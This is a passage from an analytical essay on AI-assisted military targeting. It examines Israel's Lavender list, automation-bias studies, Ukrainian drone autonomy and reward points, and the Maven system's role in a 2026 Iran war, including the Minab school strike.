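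Later work has added testimony and legal argument but no public audit of the program. The documentary *Naza*, which won a prize at Venice in September 2026, presents soldiers' accounts of the army's methods. Its co-director Yuval Abraham also wrote the Lavender investigation, so the film is not an independent check on it. A newer +972 investigation, as summarised in TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, found that the army had examined only about 150 cases by August 2026. It also found that when a strike killed someone the software had marked, the army recorded that person as a terrorist. If so, the army could not learn from the strikes how often Lavender was wrong. TRT Haber belongs to the Turkish state broadcaster, and its headline calls the Israeli army genocidal, so its summary needs caution.

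### The arithmetic of 37,000 names

B. said Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak. He spent about 20 seconds on each target he reviewed. At that speed, officers would need 37,000 × 20 = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours, to review every name. The table also shows how long 100 officers would need, each working eight hours a day.

| Time spent on each name | Total hours | Working days for 100 officers |
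|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | About a quarter of a day |
| 10 minutes | 6,167 | 8 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 23 |
| 2 hours | 74,000 | 93 |

Kingsley reports that hundreds of intelligence officers were looking for targets. They had other work, and a man's phone and address could change while his name was on the list. Even so, the army could have given every name a half-hour check over several weeks. It chose to strike sooner and to spend its analysts' time on senior commanders. One source defended that choice, saying that a junior militant did not justify the manpower.

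B. said he checked "dozens" of targets a day. At 20 seconds each, 60 checks would take 20 minutes, so this step can't have filled his shift. The check was short because the protocol, as he describes it, required him to establish only one thing. More time would have helped only if someone had also told him to open the evidence. The 20 seconds did not include the separate estimate of civilian casualties. The figure comes from one officer, but other reports often repeat it as if it were an average for the whole army.

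The error rate comes from a test that intelligence staff ran before relaxing the checks. They examined a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and found that it had identified about 90% of them correctly. If 10% of all 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. Nobody has published how many people on the list the army bombed, so this figure is not a death count.

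The estimate of 3,700 is also imprecise. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error would put the true rate between about 6.6% and 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 names. A larger uncertainty comes from the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the army tested a list of 10,000 people that was 90% correct, then lowered the threshold and added 27,000 people of whom only 70% were militants. The longer list would contain 1,000 + 8,100 = 9,100 wrong names, about a quarter of the total. The sample can measure the longer list's error rate only if staff drew it at the same threshold.

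It is also unclear what counted as correct. In one passage, +972 Magazine describes the test as measuring "affiliation with Hamas", which could include a policeman or a clerk. The law protects such people unless they belong to the armed wing or take a direct part in fighting. The error rate may therefore have been higher by the legal standard.

A program can be right about almost every civilian and still produce a list with a 10% error rate. If 3,700 of Gaza's roughly 2.26 million civilians were on the list, the program had wrongly marked only 0.16% of them. If it had wrongly marked 1%, the list would have contained 22,600 civilians. Patriot's software had the same difficulty in 2003, when nearly every aircraft in the sky was friendly, so even a low error rate could make friendly aircraft a large share of those it marked as threats.

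The check on the target's sex would have caught few of these errors. B. said that the most common mistake occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, and the check did not catch those cases. Even if half of the wrong names were women's, the check would have removed 1,850 names and left 1,850 men.

B. nonetheless trusted the statistics more than he would have trusted "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Analysts who select targets by hand do also make mistakes and may want revenge. Nobody has published the error rate of Israeli analysts working without Lavender, so the 10% figure cannot prove that the program was worse. It does show that the army expected about one in ten of the people marked to be the wrong person. The legal duty of precaution applies to each target, so an acceptable average over thousands does not satisfy it. *The Israel Defense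 Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, adds that there was no sign of any process for correcting the program while it was in use.

### Who raised the civilian-casualty threshold

A mistaken name on a target list is more dangerous when the rules let officers kill more civilians along with the target. Kingsley and his colleagues traced the main changes to these rules through military orders, which officers familiar with them confirmed.

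| Date | What the army allowed |
|---|---|
| Before the war | Often no expected civilian deaths; sometimes up to 5; rarely 10 or more |
| 7 October 2023, 1 p.m. | Mid-ranking officers could endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike, even to hit the lowest-ranking fighters |
| 8 October, 10:50 p.m. | All strikes together could endanger up to 500 civilians a day |
| Two days later | No daily limit |
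| 5 November | Officers needed special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians when striking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat |
| Late January 2024 | They needed it for nearly all strikes above 10, except those on the most senior commanders |

The military leadership issued the first order while Hamas fighters were still inside Israel. Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims* reports that, according to a senior officer, the army also feared an invasion from Lebanon and had to let lower-ranking officers approve strikes so that it could carry out thousands quickly. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine remembered a limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. One of them, B., said the limit fell to five after a week, which made it hard to bomb a house with a whole family inside, and then rose again.

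Peter Gersten, an American general in the campaign against Islamic State, said that low-level commanders there typically could not approve a strike expected to kill any civilians. Gersten himself needed permission from the head of U.S. Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15. In Gaza, a mid-ranking Israeli officer could approve such a strike.

Commanders set a threshold for expected deaths before anyone has seen the targets it will apply to. Whoever raises it from 5 to 20 decides that no general will review a strike expected to kill 12 people, without knowing who those people will be.

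Several retired American officers and legal experts defend the change. The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting* argues that it affected only who could approve a strike, and that commanders still had to judge proportionality. It also points out that the New York Times reported strikes that went ahead but not those that commanders cancelled. Both points are sound, but the article's confidence in how commanders behaved rests partly on briefings by the Israeli army. According to Ynet, defence sources said that the army had rejected hundreds of proposed targets because of the risk to civilians, but it is hard to interpret that figure without knowing how many targets were proposed.

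The defence works only if commanders made that judgement. The army insists they did so in every strike. A., who served in a target operations room, told +972 Magazine that officers could use the full allowance without special permission and that "the principle of proportionality did not exist." If he is right about his own unit, the threshold had replaced the legal test there. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, worried that mid-ranking officers might read the daily limit of 500 as a quota.

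The effect of any threshold also depends on the estimate that officers compare with it. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to judge how many residents had left each one. Officers then usually assumed that the same share of residents had left a particular building. On 16 November 2023 the army bombed a house in Gaza City where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. If 90% of the neighbourhood had left, this method would give an estimate of about two people still in the house (16 × 0.1 = 1.6). Two surviving brothers say that 52 people were inside, because relatives had moved in, and that at least 42 died. The army said it had aimed at a tunnel.

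The estimate for that strike was too low to send it to a general, even under the prewar limit of five. American special operations officers warned the Israelis about the model from November. Israeli air force analysts also urged their colleagues to watch buildings with drones before a strike, but little changed for several weeks. The army rarely counted the civilians it had killed, so officers had almost no way to find out how wrong the estimates were. Airwars counted 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people.

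### What elected leaders demanded

No published evidence shows that Israel's cabinet chose the figure of 20. Elected leaders approved few individual strikes. Four officers told Kingsley and his colleagues that senior generals, or sometimes political leaders, had to approve any attack on a Hamas commander that would endanger more than 100 civilians. Politicians mainly set the pace and tone of the war. On 7 October Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister, promised to turn the places where Hamas operated "into rubble".

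According to the Israeli journalist Nahum Barnea, chief of staff Herzi Halevi told the cabinet two days later that the air force had attacked 1,500 targets. Netanyahu banged on the table and asked why it had not hit 5,000. Halevi replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. "I'm not interested in targets," Netanyahu said, and told him to take down houses. Globetrotter's *Bomb with everything you have* (2025), which relays the exchange, gives the 1,500 as a two-day total, while Libertarian Institute's *Netanyahu Demanded the IDF Bomb Homes Without Intelligence* (2025) gives it as a daily figure. Both publications are hostile to the war, and Barnea's account is secondhand. Such a quarrel is at least plausible, since Israel National News' *Secret transcripts expose Netanyahu's clashes with top brass* (2026) describes war cabinet records full of similar disputes.

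If the exchange took place, Halevi was using the list of approved targets as a limit on his prime minister. Netanyahu's outburst cannot explain the order that raised the casualty threshold, which was already two days old. It could help explain why the army dropped its daily limit of 500 endangered civilians about a day after the meeting, but no source connects the two events. The army may have found the limit unworkable, since at 750 targets a day it allowed fewer than one endangered civilian per target.

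Lower-ranking officers felt similar pressure. B. recalled superiors shouting at his unit to bring more targets, and five officers told Kingsley and his colleagues that their units had encouraged staff to propose a certain number each day. The air force used up much of its carefully researched prewar list within days. Before software generated targets, a general could resist a demand for more by pointing out that analysts needed time to find them. That argument is weaker when a program can add targets if someone lowers the cutoff score.

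Israeli politicians have since shown that they can control such killings closely when they want to. Ynet's *New Gaza restrictions* reports that in August 2026, during a ceasefire and talks with Hamas, Netanyahu and the defence minister, Israel Katz, temporarily halted targeted killings in Gaza under American pressure. The Jerusalem Post reported that a division commander's approval had previously been enough. The new rule required the chief of staff to approve each killing personally, though soldiers could still respond at once to an immediate threat. Ynet reported that political leaders also had to approve, but Israel National News mentions only the chief of staff. The first strike under the rule killed a Hamas cell commander. The army had sometimes carried out several strikes of this kind a day.

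Even before that rule, one ceasefire strike had gone from the regional command through two branches of the general staff to the chief of staff, then to political leaders and an American coordination body, according to Ynet's *Behind the strike*. The strike wounded its target. The contrast with October 2023 suggests that the earlier delegation was a political choice, even though the generals wrote the order. Ministers could have asked to see the threshold and could have lowered it.

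### Is a brief review a real review?

Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how people check a machine's advice. The engineer Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, applied their findings to weapons and aviation in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). She argued that once a computer offers a solution, people tend to ignore contrary information or stop looking for it, and that time pressure makes this worse. Her paper is largely a review, so the strength of her argument depends on the experiments behind it.

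Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), one of the best-known studies of automation bias. All the students had accurate gauges, and half also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, its users noticed 59% of the events, while students without an aid noticed 97%. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, users followed the aid about two-thirds of the time.

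In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, saw a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make officers trust AI more without making them better at spotting its errors. However, the participants were members of the public, and their decisions put no lives at risk.

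In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested a decision closer to the one in Gaza. More than 500 participants briefly saw pictures of enemies and civilians, then had to recall which kind a particular target was and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, most people reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell well below what it had been without the robot. The pictures passed too quickly for anyone to be sure, so participants had some reason to welcome a second opinion. An officer who has a name, a score and 20 seconds to decide may be similarly unsure.

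Two studies give reason to doubt that training or diligence will solve the problem. In *Bias in the Loop*, Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because agreeing was less work. People who were sceptical of AI caught more mistakes. In an experiment by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of training in using AI diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. Those who received wrong advice in half of the cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice contained no deliberate errors.

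Other changes have helped. In a later experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer such errors when they expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) exposed some of their 24 participants to failures of an automated aid during training. These participants later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been warned that it could fail, though some still missed errors. Practice in catching a particular system's mistakes, which the US Army had not given its Patriot crews, seems to help more than general lessons about AI.

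The order in which reviewers see information also matters. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several designs with 199 people, including one that asked for a decision before showing the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. Participants liked the most effective designs least. A targeting officer could similarly read the intelligence on a man before seeing his score, but this would slow the work, and a commander who wanted more targets would notice the delay.

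None of these experiments involved trained officers using Lavender, or the American Maven system, in a war. They also measured automation bias, which is not quite what B. described. By his account, the protocol required officers to accept Lavender's judgement once they knew the target was male. Training would not correct that, because the officers were following instructions.

An army could measure how well its officers catch errors by secretly adding known civilians to the list they review, with a safeguard to keep those people out of any strike. If officers approved 45 of 50 such names, they would be catching 10% of the errors, whether they spent 20 seconds or 20 minutes on each name. No such test from Gaza appears to be public.

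## Drone autonomy and government incentives in Ukraine

Israeli officers who approved names from Lavender could have taken longer over each one. A Ukrainian drone pilot, by contrast, may have several minutes to study a target but lose control of the drone just before it arrives, because a Russian jammer has cut the radio link. Ukraine and Russia now both use software that finishes the attack without the pilot. Ukraine's government also influences what pilots attack by giving their units points for confirmed hits that they can exchange for equipment.

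### What a drone does when the link fails

Most small Ukrainian attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study based on dozens of interviews with officials, soldiers and manufacturers, explains how jammers defeat these drones. A jammer broadcasts a strong signal on the drone's frequencies and drowns out the pilot's commands. Russian units place portable jammers, which block signals within about 200 to 300 metres, beside valuable equipment and use more powerful transmitters to cover larger areas. Ukrainian jammers sometimes disrupt Ukrainian drones too. A drone can also lose contact without jamming if it drops behind a hill.

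At 100 km/h, a drone needs about 11 seconds to cross the last 300 metres. A drone that only holds its course can hit a parked tank, but it will miss a truck doing 60 km/h, which will have moved 180 metres in that time. Speed is a smaller problem for drone pilots than it was for Patriot crews. With a working link, a person could complete many of these attacks, although video can arrive two or three seconds late, which makes fast vehicles hard to hit.

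Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand what the drone will do if it loses its link. It can abort the attack, continue towards a target that a person has marked, or look for a target itself. Jamming is a strong reason for autonomy, but a fibre-optic cable between pilot and drone is an alternative. Jammers cannot affect the cable, though it restricts where the drone can fly. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine drones AI swarms* quotes a pilot, Bohdan, who expected fibre-optic drones to become more common and called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that coped badly with moving vehicles.

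### Terminal guidance

Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone through its final approach to a target that a person has chosen. CSIS describes how a widely used Ukrainian system, the VGI-9, works:

1. The pilot enters a code that unlocks the targeting function and flies towards the area.
2. If jamming interrupts the flight, the drone can hold its height, speed and direction until it comes out the other side.
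3. The pilot searches the video for a target and decides what to attack.
4. The pilot activates the lock. Software then tracks the marked object and steers towards it.
5. While the link lasts, the pilot can make small corrections.
6. If the link fails, the drone completes the attack alone.

A rival system from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, controls a drone for the last 500 metres of its flight, and dozens of units use it, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). The company told CSIS that its add-on module costs $50 to $100.

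Because the pilot picks the target, this is close to the guided missile that Horowitz and Scharre accept as meaningfully controlled. It fits less well with Roff and Moyes's condition that timely intervention must remain possible. A pilot whose screen has gone blank can't see a soldier surrender or a child run into the road, and can't stop the drone. Better software can lengthen this blind period by recognising targets from farther away. CSIS reports that drones once recognised targets from 300 metres and now do so from an average of 1 km in combat, or 2 km in ideal conditions. At 100 km/h, a drone that locks on and immediately loses its link would fly unsupervised for 11 seconds from 300 metres, 36 seconds from 1 km and 72 seconds from 2 km.

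CSIS estimates that the software raises the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%, and that units need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These estimates come from interviews, some with companies that sell the software, and not from a controlled trial. Highly skilled pilots already succeed 30–50% of the time without the software, so it would help them less. The software cannot reliably guide a drone to a tank's weakest point.

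Ukraine's use of AI-guided drones has grown quickly. In 2024 it began buying 10,000 of them, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it produced that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the armed forces wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones they bought in 2025. That November a pilot told Reuters that he could not have hit an apparent tank 20 km away without AI guidance. In September 2026 the defence ministry said that successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since January, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The ministry did not give a starting number, so the number of strikes cannot be calculated from its claim.

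### Drones that choose their own targets

On 6 July 2026, about six Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 14 km from the front. They carried cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. One drone's software selected a target, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed, struck the wall of an apartment building and fatally injured three people. Hindustan Times relays these findings from a New York Times investigation that drew on Ukrainian commanders and specialists who had examined the wreckage. A CSIS researcher called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

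The software steered badly but apparently did not misidentify those three people as a target. A drone that a pilot had locked onto a target might also have steered badly. However, Russian operators had sent this one into a city without choosing what it would hit or keeping any way to call it off.

Evidence of Ukrainian drones doing the same is weaker. InternetUA (2026) reports that a developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, told New Scientist about a trial near Bakhmut about two years earlier. After losing contact, the drones searched an area and attacked what they found. Developers say wrecked equipment and dead Russian soldiers were found there afterwards, but nobody watched the attacks as they happened, and the account comes from people who build drones. The technology had not spread widely, and CSIS found in 2025 that Ukrainians still made the decisions to engage.

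By 2026 it was harder to tell whether a person or the drone had selected a target. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had fired more than 10,000 of the American-made drones in three months, mostly with AI "guidance and targeting". The Hornet can detect, track and engage targets autonomously, but RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research institute, describes it as semi-autonomous. An outsider cannot tell how many of those strikes began with a person marking a vehicle.

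Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that a human decides to use the technology, which also leaves room for attacks in which no human decides on each target. The ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* lists two of the most common uses for models trained on its data. In one, an operator acquires the target and the drone adjusts its own final approach. In the other, a machine enters an assigned area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". The second would meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon if that logic included attacking without further approval. Ukraine had no formal definition of such weapons when CSIS studied the country.

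### How a hit becomes a drone

Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus, also called ePoints, awards points to military units for hits they can prove. A unit submits at least two videos of an attack, often one from the attacking drone and another from a surveillance drone, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). Officials check the evidence and credit the points. The unit can then use the points to order from more than 800 products on an official website, Brave1 Market. The order goes directly to the manufacturer, and the state pays. Units can also earn points for reconnaissance, logistics and evacuation, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*.

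The government changes the values as the war changes. Mykhailo Fedorov, the scheme's main promoter, was technology minister before he became defence minister.

| Date | Change | Purpose or circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | An infantryman rises from 2 points to 6 | To increase the scheme's effect |
| September 2025 | Points for infantry double to 12 | Russia is attacking with small groups of soldiers |
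| March 2026 | Snipers and small air-defence teams can earn points; new methods earn extra | To find and spread effective tactics |
| April 2026 | A Russian drone operator is worth twice an infantryman | To destroy Russian drone crews |
| December 2026 | A jet-powered Geran drone earns short-range air defences five times as much as an ordinary Shahed | To close a gap in air defence |

Civilian officials and military leaders probably share the work of setting the values. A Telegraph article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2026) says that the military leadership decides them, but the ministry announces the changes and Fedorov speaks of them as the government's own decisions.

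The sums are large enough to matter to a commander. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (2026) reports that the ministry said in August 2026 that more than 400 units had ordered $1 billion of equipment in the market's first year. About 95% of drone units had joined, according to Censor.NET's *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026).

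### Influence without an order

The points are a clear example of rewards, the last of the five ways leaders shape tactics. Suppose a crew hits its target with 40% of the drones it sends after infantrymen and 15% of those it sends after trucks, and a truck is worth 20 points. If an infantryman is worth 6 points, a drone sent after one earns 2.4 points on average and a drone sent after a truck earns 3, so the crew has a reason to hunt trucks. If an infantryman is worth 12 points, the averages are 4.8 and 3, so the crew has a reason to hunt soldiers instead, even though no minister has overruled its commander or seen the target.

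Fedorov says this works. He told Politico, in remarks relayed by Euromaidan Press (2025), that the rise from 2 points to 6 had doubled the number of Russian soldiers eliminated in a month. He said the later increase "paid off," according to The Kyiv Independent (2026). But Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads the agency that devised the scheme, told The Washington Post that the shift was a response to conditions on the battlefield. Russia had pulled its vehicles back and was sending small groups on foot, so crews would probably have hit more infantry however many points they earned for it. Russian losses also tend to rise in autumn and winter, when soldiers have less cover. In addition, units that earn points for videos have a new reason to report their hits.

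Ukraine reported 33,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded in December 2025 and over 35,300 killed or seriously wounded in March 2026, a rise of about 7%. Over the same period, the reported number of targets hit or destroyed rose from just over 100,000 to 151,200. These totals do not show crews abandoning all other targets for infantry. However, the ministry had widened the scheme in the meantime and may not have counted the same things in both months, and nobody outside the government has verified the totals.

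Supporters argue that the scheme lets Kyiv set priorities while commanders choose the equipment that suits their crews. It also makes monitoring much easier than in Feaver's model, because units want officials to see what they have done. In hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage* (2026), Fedorov says the government started the scheme to get verified data on hits. But units have no reason to volunteer videos of strikes that missed or killed the wrong person. Ministers also publicise some changes to the priorities but keep the full list of values secret.

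The main tactical objection is that points reward what a camera can confirm. An ammunition truck is worth the same number of points even on a day when it might matter far more than a dozen soldiers. Michael Kofman, a military analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Washington Post that "just killing Russian infantry" would not win the war. To correct for this, the ministry has planned a bonus for longer-range strikes, which would favour attacks on supply lines. A points scheme can also leave units with few targets in front of them short of drones. In June 2026 Fedorov announced a guaranteed monthly minimum of drones for units, according to Radio Svoboda (2026), so that supply depends less on the score.

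Others may object to assigning a point value to a person. The scheme differs from a bounty because killing enemy soldiers is lawful in war and the reward buys equipment for a unit rather than paying the pilot, but it can still affect doubtful cases. The Washington Post describes a video, submitted for points, in which a Russian soldier throws his hands above his head and starts to run as a drone reaches him. He might have been panicking or trying to surrender. A crew that earns points for a kill has a reason to decide quickly that such a soldier is not surrendering, unless capturing him earns at least as many points. This is a good reason to publish the point values and to have lawyers, as well as the officials who award points, review some of the videos.

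### Training models on the war

Ukraine also uses footage from the front to train software that finds targets. People label the vehicles, weapons and soldiers in drone video from Delta, the Ukrainian military's network for sharing battlefield information, and engineers use the labelled frames to train models to recognise similar objects. The collection, held on a platform called Avengers Labs, contains 5 million frames, most of them from Delta. CEPA's *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* explains that it needs constant additions because Russian crews weld cages and improvised armour onto their tanks, and a model trained on older pictures may no longer recognise them. If points change which targets drone crews pursue and film, they may gradually change which objects the models learn to find.

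The ministry says that its system detects 70% of enemy targets in real time and processes more than 100,000 video streams a month. The 70% figure does not include false alarms, which matter more to civilians. As with Patriot and Lavender, false alarms can make up a large share of what the software marks even if its error rate is low. Few civilians remain close to the front, but drones like the Hornet attack roads up to 200 km away, where army trucks may share the road with civilian vehicles.

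Civilians control access to the data quite tightly. The Cabinet adopted Resolution 310 in March 2026. Asters' *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains how it works. Companies apply to the defence ministry, which has 30 days to review each application and signs agreements with those that qualify. They can train and test models but cannot copy the underlying footage. Firms with ties to Russia are excluded, and exports need a separate permit. The ministry's innovation centre, which built Delta, runs the platform. The ministry also has a new AI centre, A1, whose two heads came from the civilian technology ministry, according to the defence ministry's *Defense AI Center “A1”*.

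The conditions Asters lists protect secrets and property and uphold export controls. None sets a maximum false-alarm rate or requires a person to approve the targets a finished model selects. Those decisions fall to the ministry when it buys a weapon and to the commanders who use it.

Other countries will face the same decisions. Britain signed an agreement in August 2026 that gives it access to the data and is considering using them for "decision support and target identification functions", according to Rozouvan's *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (2026). Two months earlier, Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that British defence officials were thinking of dropping the requirement that a human always choose the target.

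## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

Donald Trump ordered the war with Iran, which American and Israeli forces began together on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Within a month they had struck 13,000 targets. The American staff who planned the first day worked largely from stored intelligence about fixed sites such as naval bases, whereas a Ukrainian drone pilot usually finds a target on live video. American officers prepared strikes with software called the Maven Smart System, and on the first day they hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab.

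### From a database entry to a launch

Palantir, an American software company, makes Maven, a decision-support system that combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture for commanders. That figure comes from NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, a summary of a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former American officials. The inputs include satellite images and surveillance, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. From these accounts, a fixed target in Iran passed through roughly these steps:

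1. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which belongs to the Pentagon, kept a database that described the site.
2. Maven joined that entry to other intelligence and helped staff to generate and rank targets.
3. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers and lawyers reviewed the proposed target.
4. A commander approved or rejected it.
5. A crew launched the weapon.

Officials told Bloomberg that with Maven, work that used to take hours took minutes. Staff also used Maven in the later reviews, so some reviewers may have checked a target in the same system that had recommended it.

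Palantir and the Pentagon have not published how Maven ranks targets, but a hypothetical formula shows how an old record can rank near the top. A program might multiply a site's military value, on a scale of 1 to 10, by the probability that its database record is correct. A naval facility with a value of 8 and a probability of 95% would score 7.6, even if nobody had checked its record in five years. Halving the probability for such records would lower the score to 3.8 and move the site down the list.

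There is less evidence about Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. War on the Rocks describes Maven as running Claude and says that the system helped to generate and prioritise targets. An opinion article in Deccan Herald says that Claude reportedly analysed human intelligence, satellite imagery and targeting data but did not trigger strikes. Neither article gives a first-hand source. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV is less specific. It says that Anthropic, which has fallen out with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons, supplies AI tools to the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran. A language model could summarise reports, answer an analyst's questions or suggest an order of priority, and these uses carry different risks. There is no public information on which of these Claude did for any particular target.

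Official statements mostly concern who made the targeting decisions. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command, which ran the American campaign, said that AI tools helped leaders "cut through the noise" and decide faster than the enemy could react. He also said that people kept the final say over what to attack and when. Details of how Maven worked in this war, including its part in ranking targets, come from newspaper reports citing unnamed sources.

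### How long anyone could look

Many people reviewed the first day's targets, and they approved most of them beforehand. War on the Rocks gives 86 seconds as the time available for each decision, which is 24 hours divided by 1,000 targets. That calculation assumes one person decided on every target during the day. Reports differ on whether the 1,000 includes Israeli strikes. If it does, American reviewers had fewer targets to check.

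The Pentagon has not said how many reviewers it had, so the staffing in this table is purely illustrative.

| Illustrative staffing | Minutes available | Minutes for each of 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 reviewers on 12-hour shifts, for one day | 14,400 | 14.4 |
| The same 20 reviewers, for four days | 57,600 | 57.6 |
| One leader awake for 24 hours | 1,440 | 1.4 |
| One leader working 16 hours a day, for four days | 3,840 | 3.8 |

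The rows for four days are probably closer to what happened. Officials told Bloomberg that talks with Iran collapsed shortly before the war and that staff then had to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets within days. But several specialists have to look at each target. If five of them share the 14.4 minutes, each has less than three minutes. Sharing 57.6 minutes gives each between 11 and 12 minutes, which is enough to compare an old photograph with a new one if someone requests the new one.

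A political leader with 1.4 minutes per target can read its name and a line about the risk to civilians. Lyndon Johnson approved 16 new targets in North Vietnam in July 1967, few enough to argue about each one over lunch. A president in 2026 could still have chosen the date of the attack, the size of the first day's list, the classes of target to exclude and the civilian-casualty threshold. He could also have reviewed a few difficult cases himself. If staff had sent him the 20 most sensitive targets, a two-hour meeting would have allowed six minutes for each. The school in Minab would not have been among them, because the database listed it as a military site.

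The size of the list matters most, since cutting it to 500 would double every figure in the last column. Laurie Blank, a special counsel at the Pentagon under Joe Biden, told Bloomberg that a government that launches a war by choice has less excuse for rushing planned targets. Defenders of the pace can reply that the plan was meant to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and that a slower opening would have cost American lives. That is a good reason to launch the missiles close together, but a weaker reason to approve the targets close together. Reviews completed months ahead also go out of date, however.

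### What Trump, Hegseth and the commanders decided

Trump decided whether and when to go to war. His administration also ordered an overwhelming opening assault, and officials blamed that order for shortening the time to finalise targets, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, another summary of Bloomberg's investigation. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had promised an "AI-first" strategy in January, and during his tenure the Pentagon lost most of its specialists in preventing civilian harm.

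Sites belonging to the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, were high on the target list because that navy can disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Published accounts do not show whether Trump, Hegseth or Cooper chose this class of target. They also do not give any casualty threshold that political leaders set for the first day, or name any target that Trump or Hegseth vetoed.

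Commanders and their staffs appear to have chosen the individual sites. Sources told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that senior commanders approved strikes on targets in Iran, including the one that hit the school, after bypassing warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date. Nothing published shows Trump or Hegseth overriding a commander about a particular site. They delegated those choices, but the demand for a huge first day of strikes limited how long anyone could spend on each one.

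By July, Cooper was telling the White House that his forces had "mostly exhausted" the list, according to an Axios report cited by O'Connor. Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Brooks would call this a failure of civilian control, because the operations succeeded without serving the war's purpose. Software that finds targets faster cannot correct that failure, and the large number of targets it produces may hide the problem for a while.

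### The strike on the school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab stood on land that had once been part of an IRGC naval compound. By 2017, commercial satellite images showed walls and entrances separating it from the base, and a 2018 image showed bright paint and a football pitch. American intelligence analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as an IRGC facility.

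According to a New York Times report cited by NDTV, targeting officials used satellite imagery that was seven years old and did not show the school. But an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch, so either the imagery was older or nobody recognised the building it showed as a school.

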